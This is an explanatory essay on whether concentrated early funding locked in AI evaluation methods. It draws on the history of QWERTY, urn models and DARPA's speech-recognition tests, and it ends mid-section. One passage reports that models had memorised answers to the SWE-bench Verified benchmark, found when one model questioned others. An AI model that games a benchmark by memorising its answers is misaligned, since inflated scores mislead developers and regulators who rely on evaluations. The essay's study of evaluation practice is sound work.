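# How Concentrated Early Funding Shapes Which AI Evaluation Methods Become Standard

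## AI evaluation, its funders and what lock-in would mean

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an artificial intelligence model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone could make it do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate models before release and publish the results in a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and risks. Customers, investors and, increasingly, regulators read the scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, test scores will help decide which general-purpose models count as carrying "systemic risk", a label that brings extra legal duties.

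Most of this work uses a fairly small set of methods, and a few funders paid for much of the early research on those methods done outside the developers. The funding may have determined which methods became standard, but there are other explanations, and nobody can rerun the years after 2022 with different donors to see which is right.

### Five kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark covering mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, it consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with a known solution that a quick internet search will not turn up. The model gives one answer per question. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, uses a language model to compare each answer with the reference and reports the percentage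 correct. When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o1 led with 8.3%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, and Artificial Analysis later listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. Human experts score roughly 90% in their own fields. Once the questions exist, a test like this is cheap to repeat, and developers can run it many times while a model is still in training.

In an agent benchmark, the model acts over many steps in a computer environment instead of answering single questions. The best-known one for programming is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. The model receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source software projects, along with the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some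 of those tests fail on the old code and pass only if the bug is gone, others check that the change has broken nothing else, and the fix must pass them all. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified.

In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke a system into doing something it should not, adjusting their approach as they go instead of working through a fixed set of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK's AI Security Institute and Microsoft's AI Red Team among those who tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was between two and three weeks. In a milder use of the technique, OpenAI set GPT-5 to question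 three other models over 15 turns, changing tactics after each reply, to find out whether they had memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified. All three had memorised some. Red-teaming produces a list of failures, and a short list may mean either that the model is safe or that the testers happened to miss its failures.

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the samples did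 not know which group had produced them. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence, so the main measure showed no uplift. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though this fell just short of statistical significance. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on tasks done at a computer, novices with models beat novices with only the internet, and also beat experts.

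Trials like these are slow, and METR (2026) concluded that rigorous long studies do not fit developers' release schedules. METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of its staff was a senior author of the laboratory trial. It also concluded that the main barrier to more trials, ahead of cost, is a shortage of talented staff, especially people who can run the operation. If so, a larger grant would not on its own have made uplift studies as standard as benchmarks, although early funding might have paid to train the staff who are now in short supply.

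An audit examines the developer as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They think current practice reaches at best the lowest of their four levels of assurance. A review that METR (2026) published in May gives an idea of such work. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR read that argument alongside unpublished material from Anthropic and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a much lighter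 outside assessment, which gives companies letter grades in six domains and draws partly on a questionnaire sent to them.

### What the methods are for

These procedures differ in aim as well as technique. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six paradigms based on their goals, methods and research cultures. Studies in a paradigm share aims, methods and assumptions, and a few papers belong to more than one.

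| Paradigm | What the researchers do | Main aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Give different systems the same tasks and compare scores | Comparison | 72 (57%) |
| Exploratory | Design tests of a hypothesis about how a system behaves | Understanding | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | Infer underlying abilities from responses, often with tools from psychology | Understanding | 15 (12%) |
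| Evals | Look for unsafe behaviour or dangerous abilities, often by red-teaming | Assurance and understanding | 13 (10%) |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seek guarantees or bounds on behaviour, as in software verification | Assurance | 10 (7.9%) |
| Real-world impact | Run trials of people working with AI | Comparison | 4 (3.2%) |

Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench fall under benchmarking, red-teaming under evals, and uplift studies under real-world impact. Audits have no row because the survey covers the behaviour of AI systems, not the conduct of companies.

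The counts are a poor guide to how widely each method is used. Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety rather than completeness, and they warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented, though their search for unusual work would have the opposite effect. Still, a gap of 72 to 4 is large. Burden and colleagues attribute the scarcity of real-world trials to ethical constraints, logistics and slowness, all of which could limit such trials even if funders did not prefer other methods.

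The difference in aims also complicates any claim that the best method won. A benchmark can rank twenty models in an afternoon, but it cannot put a limit on the worst thing any of them might do. Trials with human participants can test whether a model's help matters in practice, though they take so long that the model is out of date by the time the results are published. Which method is more useful depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and a developer choosing between two versions of its own model has a different purpose from a regulator looking for assurance.

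### Who pays

Philanthropic foundations fund evaluation through grants, and they can also steer it by announcing what they want to fund. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, argued that existing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities were inadequate and called for harder ones that would stay informative as models improved. Governments also give grants, and some employ their own testers. UK AISI has been building an evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Developers pay for their own internal testing and for some of the outside work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside evaluation as typically something a company opts in to or commissions, with the company controlling the terms in both cases.

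Venture investors play a less direct part. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes capital flowing to developers whose models score well, which makes high scores on current benchmarks more valuable. The paper's simulation assumes this flow, so it is only a plausible mechanism.

One project can draw on several of these sources. The funders of the laboratory trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by developers, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity work. Each had one representative on the advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. A study's list of funders therefore does not show who chose the method. Still, the same funders recur across evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards and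 found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside work.

### Path dependence, lock-in and standards

Early funding is money a method receives before it has many users or established rivals. For tests of frontier models (the most capable models of their day), this period was roughly 2022 to 2024.

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events, so that a different start could have led to a different outcome. For example, early custom settled which side of the road a country drives on, and neither side is better. Lock-in is the further claim that an option persists because switching away from it is hard, even if a better one exists. Economists often attribute this to increasing returns, where each new user makes an option more attractive to the next. In AI evaluation, much of the difficulty is that a developer that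 drops a benchmark can no longer compare its new model with all the old ones. Persistence alone proves neither path dependence nor lock-in, since people may keep using a method because it works.

A method is standard if developers, public institutes or laws use it by default, so that departing from it needs a reason. It need not have an agreed technical specification, and Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as far from standardised. Rules can still make a method the default. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of each systemic risk they identify. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples in its summary of the Code. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also includes uplift studies in its guidance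 on good practice. Uplift studies are thus becoming standard in rules and guidance, but they are still rarely carried out.

Lock-in could apply to a general method (such as benchmarking), a particular benchmark, or an organisation that does the testing, and the three can fare quite differently. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had examined 138 problems that one of its models kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also had evidence that models had memorised answers. OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation on July 8 (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the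 benchmark's tasks were broken.

Other developers were free to keep using both benchmarks, but SWE-Bench Pro lost its most prominent endorsement in under five months. OpenAI then asked the field for new coding benchmarks, this time written from scratch by experienced programmers. The benchmarks were easy to give up, but the method behind them remained in use after two failures in a row, either because it is hard to abandon or because no other method works as well.

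Lock-in of an organisation is also different from lock-in of a method. METR, for example, has reviewed a developer's risk argument and contributed to a laboratory trial, which are very different methods. Such an organisation could keep its position while the methods changed, or lose it while others adopted its methods.

### Three views and where they part

On one view, early funding locked in the methods the first funders chose, because those methods gained users, trained staff and past results that later funders and testers had to build on. On a second view, the more useful method wins, so funders at most sped up the spread of methods that would have caught on anyway. On a third view, developers and governments decide which methods become standard, regardless of who paid for the research, because they control access to the models and write the rules.

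Concentration of funding matters because dozens of funders acting independently could hardly have imposed a common choice of evaluation methods. But it does not prove that funders imposed one, since a few funders might all have backed the methods that deserved it. Timing is a stricter test, because money that arrived after a method had caught on cannot explain why it did. Money that came earlier may have caused the adoption or merely predicted it.

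The views differ more sharply on whether a standard can be replaced. Lock-in implies that a flawed standard will outlast a better alternative. If usefulness determines what becomes standard, users should leave once the flaws are known. If developers and governments determine it, users should leave when a developer or government tells them to. The SWE-bench episode fits both of these last two views, because a leading developer found the flaws.

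The hardest question to answer from the record is whether rival methods were crowded out, meaning that workable alternatives existed but failed for lack of money or users. It is hard because a method that nobody funded leaves few papers behind. The four real-world studies in the survey might be the remains of a crowded-out rival, or they might only reflect how hard it is to run trials on people.

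The views also differ over what happens when funders change. If a method depended on its funders, its use should decline when they leave or when new ones arrive with other preferences. If it stays in use, the reason is harder to identify, since users may keep it for its merits or because they have too much invested in it to stop. Distinguishing these explanations requires a case in which users kept the old method even though a better one was available.

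## The view that early money locks methods in

Suppose two ways of testing frontier models looked about equally promising in 2022, and a funder backed one of them. People who wanted grants, jobs or results to compare with their own then had a reason to choose that method, and each person who chose it gave the next a slightly stronger reason. Within a few years the method could be standard, even if nobody had judged it better than the other and the funder had never meant to set a standard.

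Economists worked out this kind of argument in the 1980s for technologies that compete for users. Their best-known example is the typewriter keyboard.

### How QWERTY won

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who filed for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. The machine's typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. The typist could not see the printing point, so a jam went unnoticed while the machine printed the same letter over and over. Sholes spent years moving the keys out of alphabetical order to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington, the arms maker, finished the layout in 1873. Its success was still uncertain at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines and rival designs that did not jam were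 appearing. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

In David's account, touch typing made QWERTY the standard keyboard layout. It arrived late in the 1880s, adapted from the start to Remington's QWERTY keyboard, and gave the typing business three features that together produced lock-in. First, machines and skills depended on each other, since a typewriter is worth more to an office if typists know its layout (David calls this technical interrelatedness). Second, the whole system became cheaper to use as one layout spread, because typists learned the layout most offices owned and offices bought the one most typists knew. Third, a typist's training was hard to undo. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply by the 1890s, so they adapted to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering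 QWERTY too.

August Dvorak patented a different keyboard layout in 1932. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, although the economists Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that the world is stuck with an inferior keyboard. An ordinary employer had little reason to pay for such training, since the typist could take the skill to another firm.

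This story has no donor, but Remington's small head start had the effect that early grants are supposed to have had in AI evaluation. David adds that expectations can magnify such a lead, because people may choose a system because they expect others to choose it. A large funder could therefore influence a field by announcing what it intends to support, before spending any money.

### Lock-in when users want different things

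The buyers in David's account cared only about which layout typists knew. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that lock-in can also happen when users have real and conflicting preferences. In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as it gains users. Half the people naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other.

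In an invented example of how this might work in evaluation, developers value a benchmark at 10 and a slower method that gives more assurance at 6, regulators value them the other way round, and each existing user of a method adds 1 to its value for the next. At first everyone follows their own preference. But once the benchmark is five users ahead, its lead makes it worth 6 + 5 = 11 to a regulator, compared with 10 for the slower method, and from then on everyone picks the benchmark. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to simulating the model, explains that one technology always eventually gets far enough ahead for this to happen. Which technology gets ahead depends on the order in which people happen to arrive.

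With these numbers, one method gets five users ahead after 25 arrivals on average. If a funder pays for three users of the benchmark before anyone else arrives, the benchmark's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, and paying for five guarantees that it wins. Someone who wanted to reverse the result 100 users later would have to pay for about 100 users of the other method just to get regulators to follow their own preference again. Arthur concluded that the winning path need not be efficient and that standard taxes or subsidies would not easily change it.

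The example also shows how methods with different purposes can still compete. In Arthur's model, the regulators use the benchmark because everyone else does, even though they never change their minds about what they need.

### What a gift is worth, early and late

An even simpler model shows how much the timing and concentration of money could matter. An urn holds one ball for method A and one for method B. Each new user draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same kind. Users therefore copy a random predecessor, regardless of the method's merit. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, and David used a version of it to explain how the QWERTY keyboard became standard. A grant adds balls to the urn, which represent the users, staff and results that the money buys.

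| Gift to method A | When it arrives | A's expected final share | Chance that A ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 balls | At the start | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 8 balls | After 100 users | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 408 balls | After 100 users | 0.90 | Over 0.999 |

On average, each draw leaves the proportions unchanged, so A's expected final share equals its expected share just after the gift. At the start, eight extra balls give A nine of the ten balls in the urn, and B then finishes ahead in only one of every 512 runs. After 100 users the urn holds 102 balls, on average 51 of each kind, so the same gift gives A 59 of 110. A donor who arrives that late needs 408 balls, 51 times as many, to raise A's expected share to nine-tenths.

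The concentration of funding also affects how far early money tilts the outcome. If one donor with eight balls tosses a coin to decide which method gets them all, A's expected share is either 0.9 or 0.1. If eight donors have one ball each and toss separate coins, A's expected share lies between 0.4 and 0.6 about seven times in ten, and reaches 0.9 or 0.1 only once in 128. The total sum is the same, but the donors' choices mostly cancel out, provided they decide separately. Eight foundations that all consult the same advisers are in effect tossing one coin, so a long list of funders may reflect a single choice.

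In this urn B usually survives. A's share can settle at any level, and even after the early gift B keeps a tenth on average. That changes if returns are stronger than proportional, so that a method with twice as many users is more than twice as attractive. David reports that Arthur and two co-authors proved that if returns increase without limit in this way, one colour's share tends to 100%. Their theorem does not identify the winning colour in advance.

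For example, suppose users choose in proportion to the square of the number of balls, so a method with twice as many balls is four times as attractive. Without a gift, every later user copies the first one in 54% of runs. With the early gift of eight balls to A, B never gains a user in 89% of runs. Late money has almost no effect. If B has taken all of the first 100 users, giving A eight balls raises A's chance of attracting the next user from about 1 in 10,000 to just under 1%.

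It is unclear which urn model AI evaluation resembles. Unlike a typist, who learns one keyboard, a developer can report a dozen benchmarks in the same system card, which should leave room for minority methods. The keyboard comparison fits better for methods that use up a scarce resource.

### When history matters only for a while

The political scientist Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, thinks scholars claim path dependence too readily, and several of Page's distinctions weaken a hasty version of the argument about AI. In a Pólya urn, for instance, the order of users' choices doesn't matter, since three draws of A followed by one of B leave the same urn as one of B followed by three of A. Page reserves the term "path dependent" for processes in which order does matter. An early gift still has more influence than a late one, because it changes the odds for everyone who draws after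 it.

History can also shape what happens along the way without shaping where things end up. In Page's example, whether farmers or gold miners went west first affected which regions of the American West filled up in the 1850s, but people would probably have moved west from Ohio in any case. Page also cites a theorem that a process has the same long-run pattern wherever it started if it has a limited number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other. Early grants could thus have determined which methods developers used in 2024 and have no influence on which they use in 2034. Anyone who claims lasting lock-in has to identify something that made it impossible to return to other methods or changed the rules for moving between them.

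Page also shows that increasing returns do not guarantee that the early leader wins. In one example, each draw of either colour makes that colour more likely to come up next, yet brown always wins because its returns are much stronger. If benchmarks have an advantage like brown's, early funding only sped up a result that would have happened anyway. Evidence that each new user makes a benchmark more attractive cannot rule this out.

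Some of Page's other examples support the lock-in view. Any fixed limit on money, time or space can make early choices decisive, even without increasing returns, because choosing one option uses up what another would have needed. Page describes an urn with ten balls in each of two colours. Each of the first 19 draws permanently removes a ball, so every later draw produces the one that remains. Grant budgets, experienced staff and weeks of access to an unreleased model are similarly limited. A tester who spends the whole access period on red-teaming has no time left for a trial with human participants. This is the most plausible form of the view for slow, expensive methods, since it does not require anyone to copy anyone else.

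Funders can also counteract lock-in. Page's "Balancing Process" adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, so the urn always drifts back towards an even split. A funder who looks for neglected work behaves like this. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed describes how the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Funders who applied the neglectedness test to evaluation methods as well as problems would give less to a method as it became popular, and the effect of early money would fade.

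### What could hold an evaluation method in place

Keyboards compete in a market, but grantmakers, laboratories and regulators make many of the choices in AI evaluation. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, Pierson (2000) extended the economists' argument to public institutions and thought some courses of action there were almost impossible to reverse once introduced. The same condition produces lock-in in both settings. According to the notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users will stay with an inferior technology unless the total discounted future gain from a better one exceeds the cost of switching. In AI evaluation, that cost could have five sources.

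Past scores are the most familiar source of lock-in, since a switch makes them useless for comparison. Railways faced a similar problem with track gauges. According to EH.net's encyclopedia entry on *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. Developers do compare their scores with those of rivals, but the idea that they keep a benchmark to preserve this comparison is a conjecture. OpenAI's decisions to drop SWE-bench Verified and then its successor count against it, because if past scores mattered that much, developers should have kept using those benchmarks. Past scores also cannot explain why the format survived, because a new benchmark in the same format starts with no past scores.

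Trained staff are a more plausible source of lock-in, given the shortage that METR found. It is a reasonable conjecture that grants for benchmarks in 2022 to 2024 would have trained people to build more benchmarks, and that grants for trials would have trained people to run trials. But METR has moved between quite different methods, which suggests that an organisation's skills carry over to new methods better than a typist's carried over to new keyboard layouts.

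Shared software, such as the code that sets up an agent's computer environment and grades its work, makes the next test in the same format cheaper. The size of that saving is conjecture, and the keyboard story is a reason not to give it much weight, because typing habits lasted even after the equipment became easy to convert.

It is well documented that access to unreleased models is scarce, as it was for GPT-5's outside testers, and that developers control it. A developer might reasonably give the next opening to a tester it already knows, and early grants could have funded their first contact. But no funder grants this access, so the evidence for scarcity fits equally well with the view that developers set the standard. The lock-in view also requires that developers chose testers because of their early grants, which is still conjecture.

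The remaining source is people who receive money and later help give it out. If early grantees go on to review proposals, advise foundations or manage grants, they may in good faith favour the methods they know. This would be a powerful mechanism, because it would steer even new funders' money towards the old choice. Comparing the people who reviewed evaluation grants with earlier lists of grantees would test it. Without that comparison, there is only indirect evidence, from research on the community that many of these people belong to.

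### Who makes this argument about AI

The fullest study of that community is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It describes the people working on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community grew out of several overlapping circles, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Others formed around longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, and around the study of threats to humanity's survival.

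Money prompted the research, which began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune was flowing into these causes through the FTX Future Fund, Ahmed told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). The team first used the Fund's grants to find out who was doing AI safety work, then studied documents and interviewed people. They examined four activities that keep the community going: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

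Ahmed and colleagues concluded that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might find the ideas in a campus reading group, take career advice from an organisation that shares them, join an AI company, and read safety papers on the same web forums in the evening. Page argues that path dependence requires routines, social connections and habits of thought to build up around an institution, as they would in this example. Ahmed also told Hendrix that the Fund's money reached outsiders, including some computer science professors who used it to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and regarded it as just another grant.

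Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to show that funding fixed any method of evaluation, and they do not show it. Safety research is one of their four activities, but they asked how a community sustains itself and largely left aside parallel communities such as AI ethics. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the reliance on forums and personal networks comes from concentrated funding or is typical of young research fields. Choosing a community because it is receiving a lot of money also makes it hard to tell whether the money or the cohesion came first. Ahmed recalled noticing as a graduate student, before the Fund existed, that these people were already a tight cluster, which would mean that the money enlarged a community that had formed without it.

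The review process was also unusual. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about power in AI, and Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Shared assumptions may therefore have gone unchallenged, and the paper's readers make much the same complaint about AI safety.

Later writers have drawn stronger conclusions from the study. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads it as a warning of "epistemic monoculture", in which everybody in a field comes to think alike, and notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code of openness that would let outsiders check claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, describing evaluation researchers as part of an insular community with shared methods and overlapping funding networks. It argues that the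 community's concern with catastrophe has shaped the published safety frameworks in which developers say what they will test for. Neither work traces a particular method to a particular grant.

Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue with Burrell, made the crowding-out argument most directly. He told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views might be available if funders spread resources more widely. But the figure concerns policy staff, and a fellowship for one person does not by itself exclude another person's views. The argument depends on a fixed number of places, as in Page's urn, a condition that congressional offices may come closer to meeting than research does.

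Other evidence concerns how separate the AI safety community is. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed over 6,000 papers and found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly keep to their own field, with fragile links between the two. In 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, disagrees and calls the community international and interdisciplinary. But Frazier counts people who have merely raised similar doubts about AI, and almost any community looks broad by that definition. *Mind the Gap!* is better evidence, though it measures distance from AI ethics and cannot show that safety researchers all use the same methods. The two fields might also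 have drifted apart without any influence from funders, since their aims differ.

The economic theory behind lock-in is sound, given its assumptions, and there is good evidence of a close-knit community with funding. The weakest part of the case is the claim that a grant for one method turns into an advantage that a better method could not overcome.

### What the view predicts

If early money locks methods in, a sum spent before a method has users should have far more effect than the same sum spent later. The dates of particular grants therefore matter, including those of Open Philanthropy's grants for agent benchmarks, but late grants are more informative than early ones. When a funder puts a large sum behind a better method after a worse one has become established, the better method should fail to replace it if the lock-in view is right, and should succeed if usefulness determines which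 methods become standard.

The view also implies that two research communities with the same needs but different first funders should end up with different methods, and keep them after learning about each other's. If the more useful method becomes standard, the two communities should converge. If developers and governments decide which methods become standard, methods should differ where the companies or rules differ, whoever the first funders were.

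Finally, if early money locks methods in, switching should be harder for some users than for others. An organisation with ten years of past results and a staff trained on the old method would lose more by switching than a new one would. When a better option appears, the newest users should therefore switch first and the oldest last, even if they agree about which option is better. Neither rival view gives any reason to expect that order. Observing it requires a funded standard that has a serious competitor and both long-standing and recent users. Such cases are easier to find in older fields, like the production of global health estimates, than in AI evaluation.

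## The view that the more useful method wins: DARPA and speech recognition

The keyboard story may be wrong. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the record of competition between early keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. The wartime Navy study that David cited looks especially weak because, according to an article archived on Yarchive, Dvorak himself oversaw it as the Navy's chief expert in time-and-motion studies. In the mid-1950s the US government commissioned a properly controlled study from Earle Strong, as MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard* recounts, and his results ended serious efforts to switch. Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite did find Dvorak typists faster, but only by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%.

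Defenders of the keyboard story reply that nobody has offered a credible rival explanation of why QWERTY became the standard. They may be right, but a keyboard can become the standard by accident and still be about as good as any other.

### When persistence counts as a failure

Five years later, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis turned this point into a general test by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence. To see how these would apply to evaluation, suppose a funder in 2023 pays for one of two sets of chemistry questions for testing AI models, and developers then keep using that set because their old scores depend on it.

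In first-degree path dependence, the two sets are equally good, so the funder's choice has a lasting effect but does no harm. In the second degree, the chosen set turns out to be worse, perhaps because models memorise its answers more easily, but nobody could have known that in 2023. Developers may regret the choice and find it hard to undo, but it was reasonable when the funder made it. In the third degree, someone knew, or could have found out, that the other set was better by enough to justify adopting it, but developers still ended up with the worse one, for example because each was waiting for the others to move. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a failure, because only then could a feasible arrangement have produced a better result.

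They think such failures are rare because anyone who notices one can profit by fixing it. They take an example from Arthur in which the first user gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B becomes better once it has more than thirty users. If people know these numbers and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows them, choosing A is a mistake they couldn't have avoided. An avoidable failure happens only if someone knows that B is better but does nothing, and users consider only their own immediate payoff. Even then, the owner of B could pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones.

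The history of video recorders fits this argument well. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 with one-hour tapes and had almost no competition in the American home market for nearly two years. The rival VHS format, from JVC and Matsushita, used a larger cassette that held more tape, so it could record for longer at the same picture quality. RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Buyers wanted a format that other people used, because they swapped and rented tapes, but Sony's head start did not make up for Betamax's shorter recordings.

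The argument is weaker for evaluation methods than for video formats. JVC and Matsushita promoted VHS because they expected to profit from a large market. Nobody owns benchmarking or the human trial in that sense, so the inventor of a better method cannot charge later users to cover the cost of winning over the first ones. A foundation could pay that cost, but it has no sales to lose if it backs the worse method. Developers also bear much of the expense of safety testing, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets, but add that less is known about other settings.

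Their criterion is also so strict that it nearly rules out failure by definition. If developers keep a poor test because coordinating a switch would cost too much, Liebowitz and Margolis treat that cost like any other and conclude that no feasible improvement existed. Still, they are right about the burden of proof. Anyone who blames early funders for a bad standard should be able to name a better method and show that people could have recognised and adopted it at the time.

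### Before the common test

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, did more than any other funder to make benchmarks standard in AI, but it did not invent them. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces shared test data back to Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs in the early 1960s. They had 50 people write the alphabet and the digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards so that they could test rival handwriting recognition methods on the same data. One method that its inventors had reported as 78.4% accurate scored 19.6%. Other laboratories asked for the cards, and Highleyman offered to send them to anyone who paid for copying and shipping.

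Character-recognition researchers thus adopted a shared benchmark because they found it useful, without a large funder pushing them to. But the practice took another quarter-century to become a norm in AI more widely.

DARPA mostly funded people it trusted. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes a $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963, worth over $20 million today, and decades of further grants to a few elite universities with few conditions attached. Even in the 1980s, many of the agency's programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they judged projects by the "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" of the researchers presenting them.

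John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, thought much of this money was wasted. In 1966 he wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the National Academies of Sciences. Three years later he published a much harsher letter about speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and from which nobody learned anything. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in a reply preserved by SAILDART (1969) that Pierce had not named the exceptions to his criticism. McCarthy disagreed with Pierce but admitted that he had not conducted a survey, and neither man had a measurement that could settle the matter.

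DARPA tried numerical targets before it tried common tests. Its Speech Understanding Research programme ran from 1971 to 1976. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* gives the main goal as a system that could handle about 1,000 words with less than 10% semantic error by 1976. A semantic error occurs when the machine fails to do what the speaker asked, so a system could mishear several words without making one. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target, but DARPA stopped funding speech recognition for about a decade. Later researchers did not adopt the programme's scoring method.

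DARPA's 1970s speech recognition programme is the nearest thing to a control case, because it also gave researchers money and a numerical target. Those were not enough to create a lasting standard. The 1980s programme added shared test data and regular public comparisons. The two programmes are not fully comparable, though, because computers in the 1970s were much weaker, and the statistical methods that later did well in the tests needed more data and computing power than researchers then had. A shared test might have attracted less interest in 1976 because there was less progress to measure.

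### How the common test worked

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed that researchers compete for grants by running their systems on data they had never seen. Charles Wayne, who had recently arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest. Researchers came to call this approach the common task method. Orr and Kang give Wayne most of the credit for the return of DARPA funding in 1986.

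Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, lists the parts of DARPA's evaluation method in teaching slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020). DARPA began each project by publishing a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, written in consultation with researchers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that was not competing, wrote and published the scoring software. Every team received the same training data and a development set for checking its progress. The organisers held back a final set of recordings for periodic public evaluations, so no team could tune its system to the answers.

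The usual score for speech was the word error rate:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

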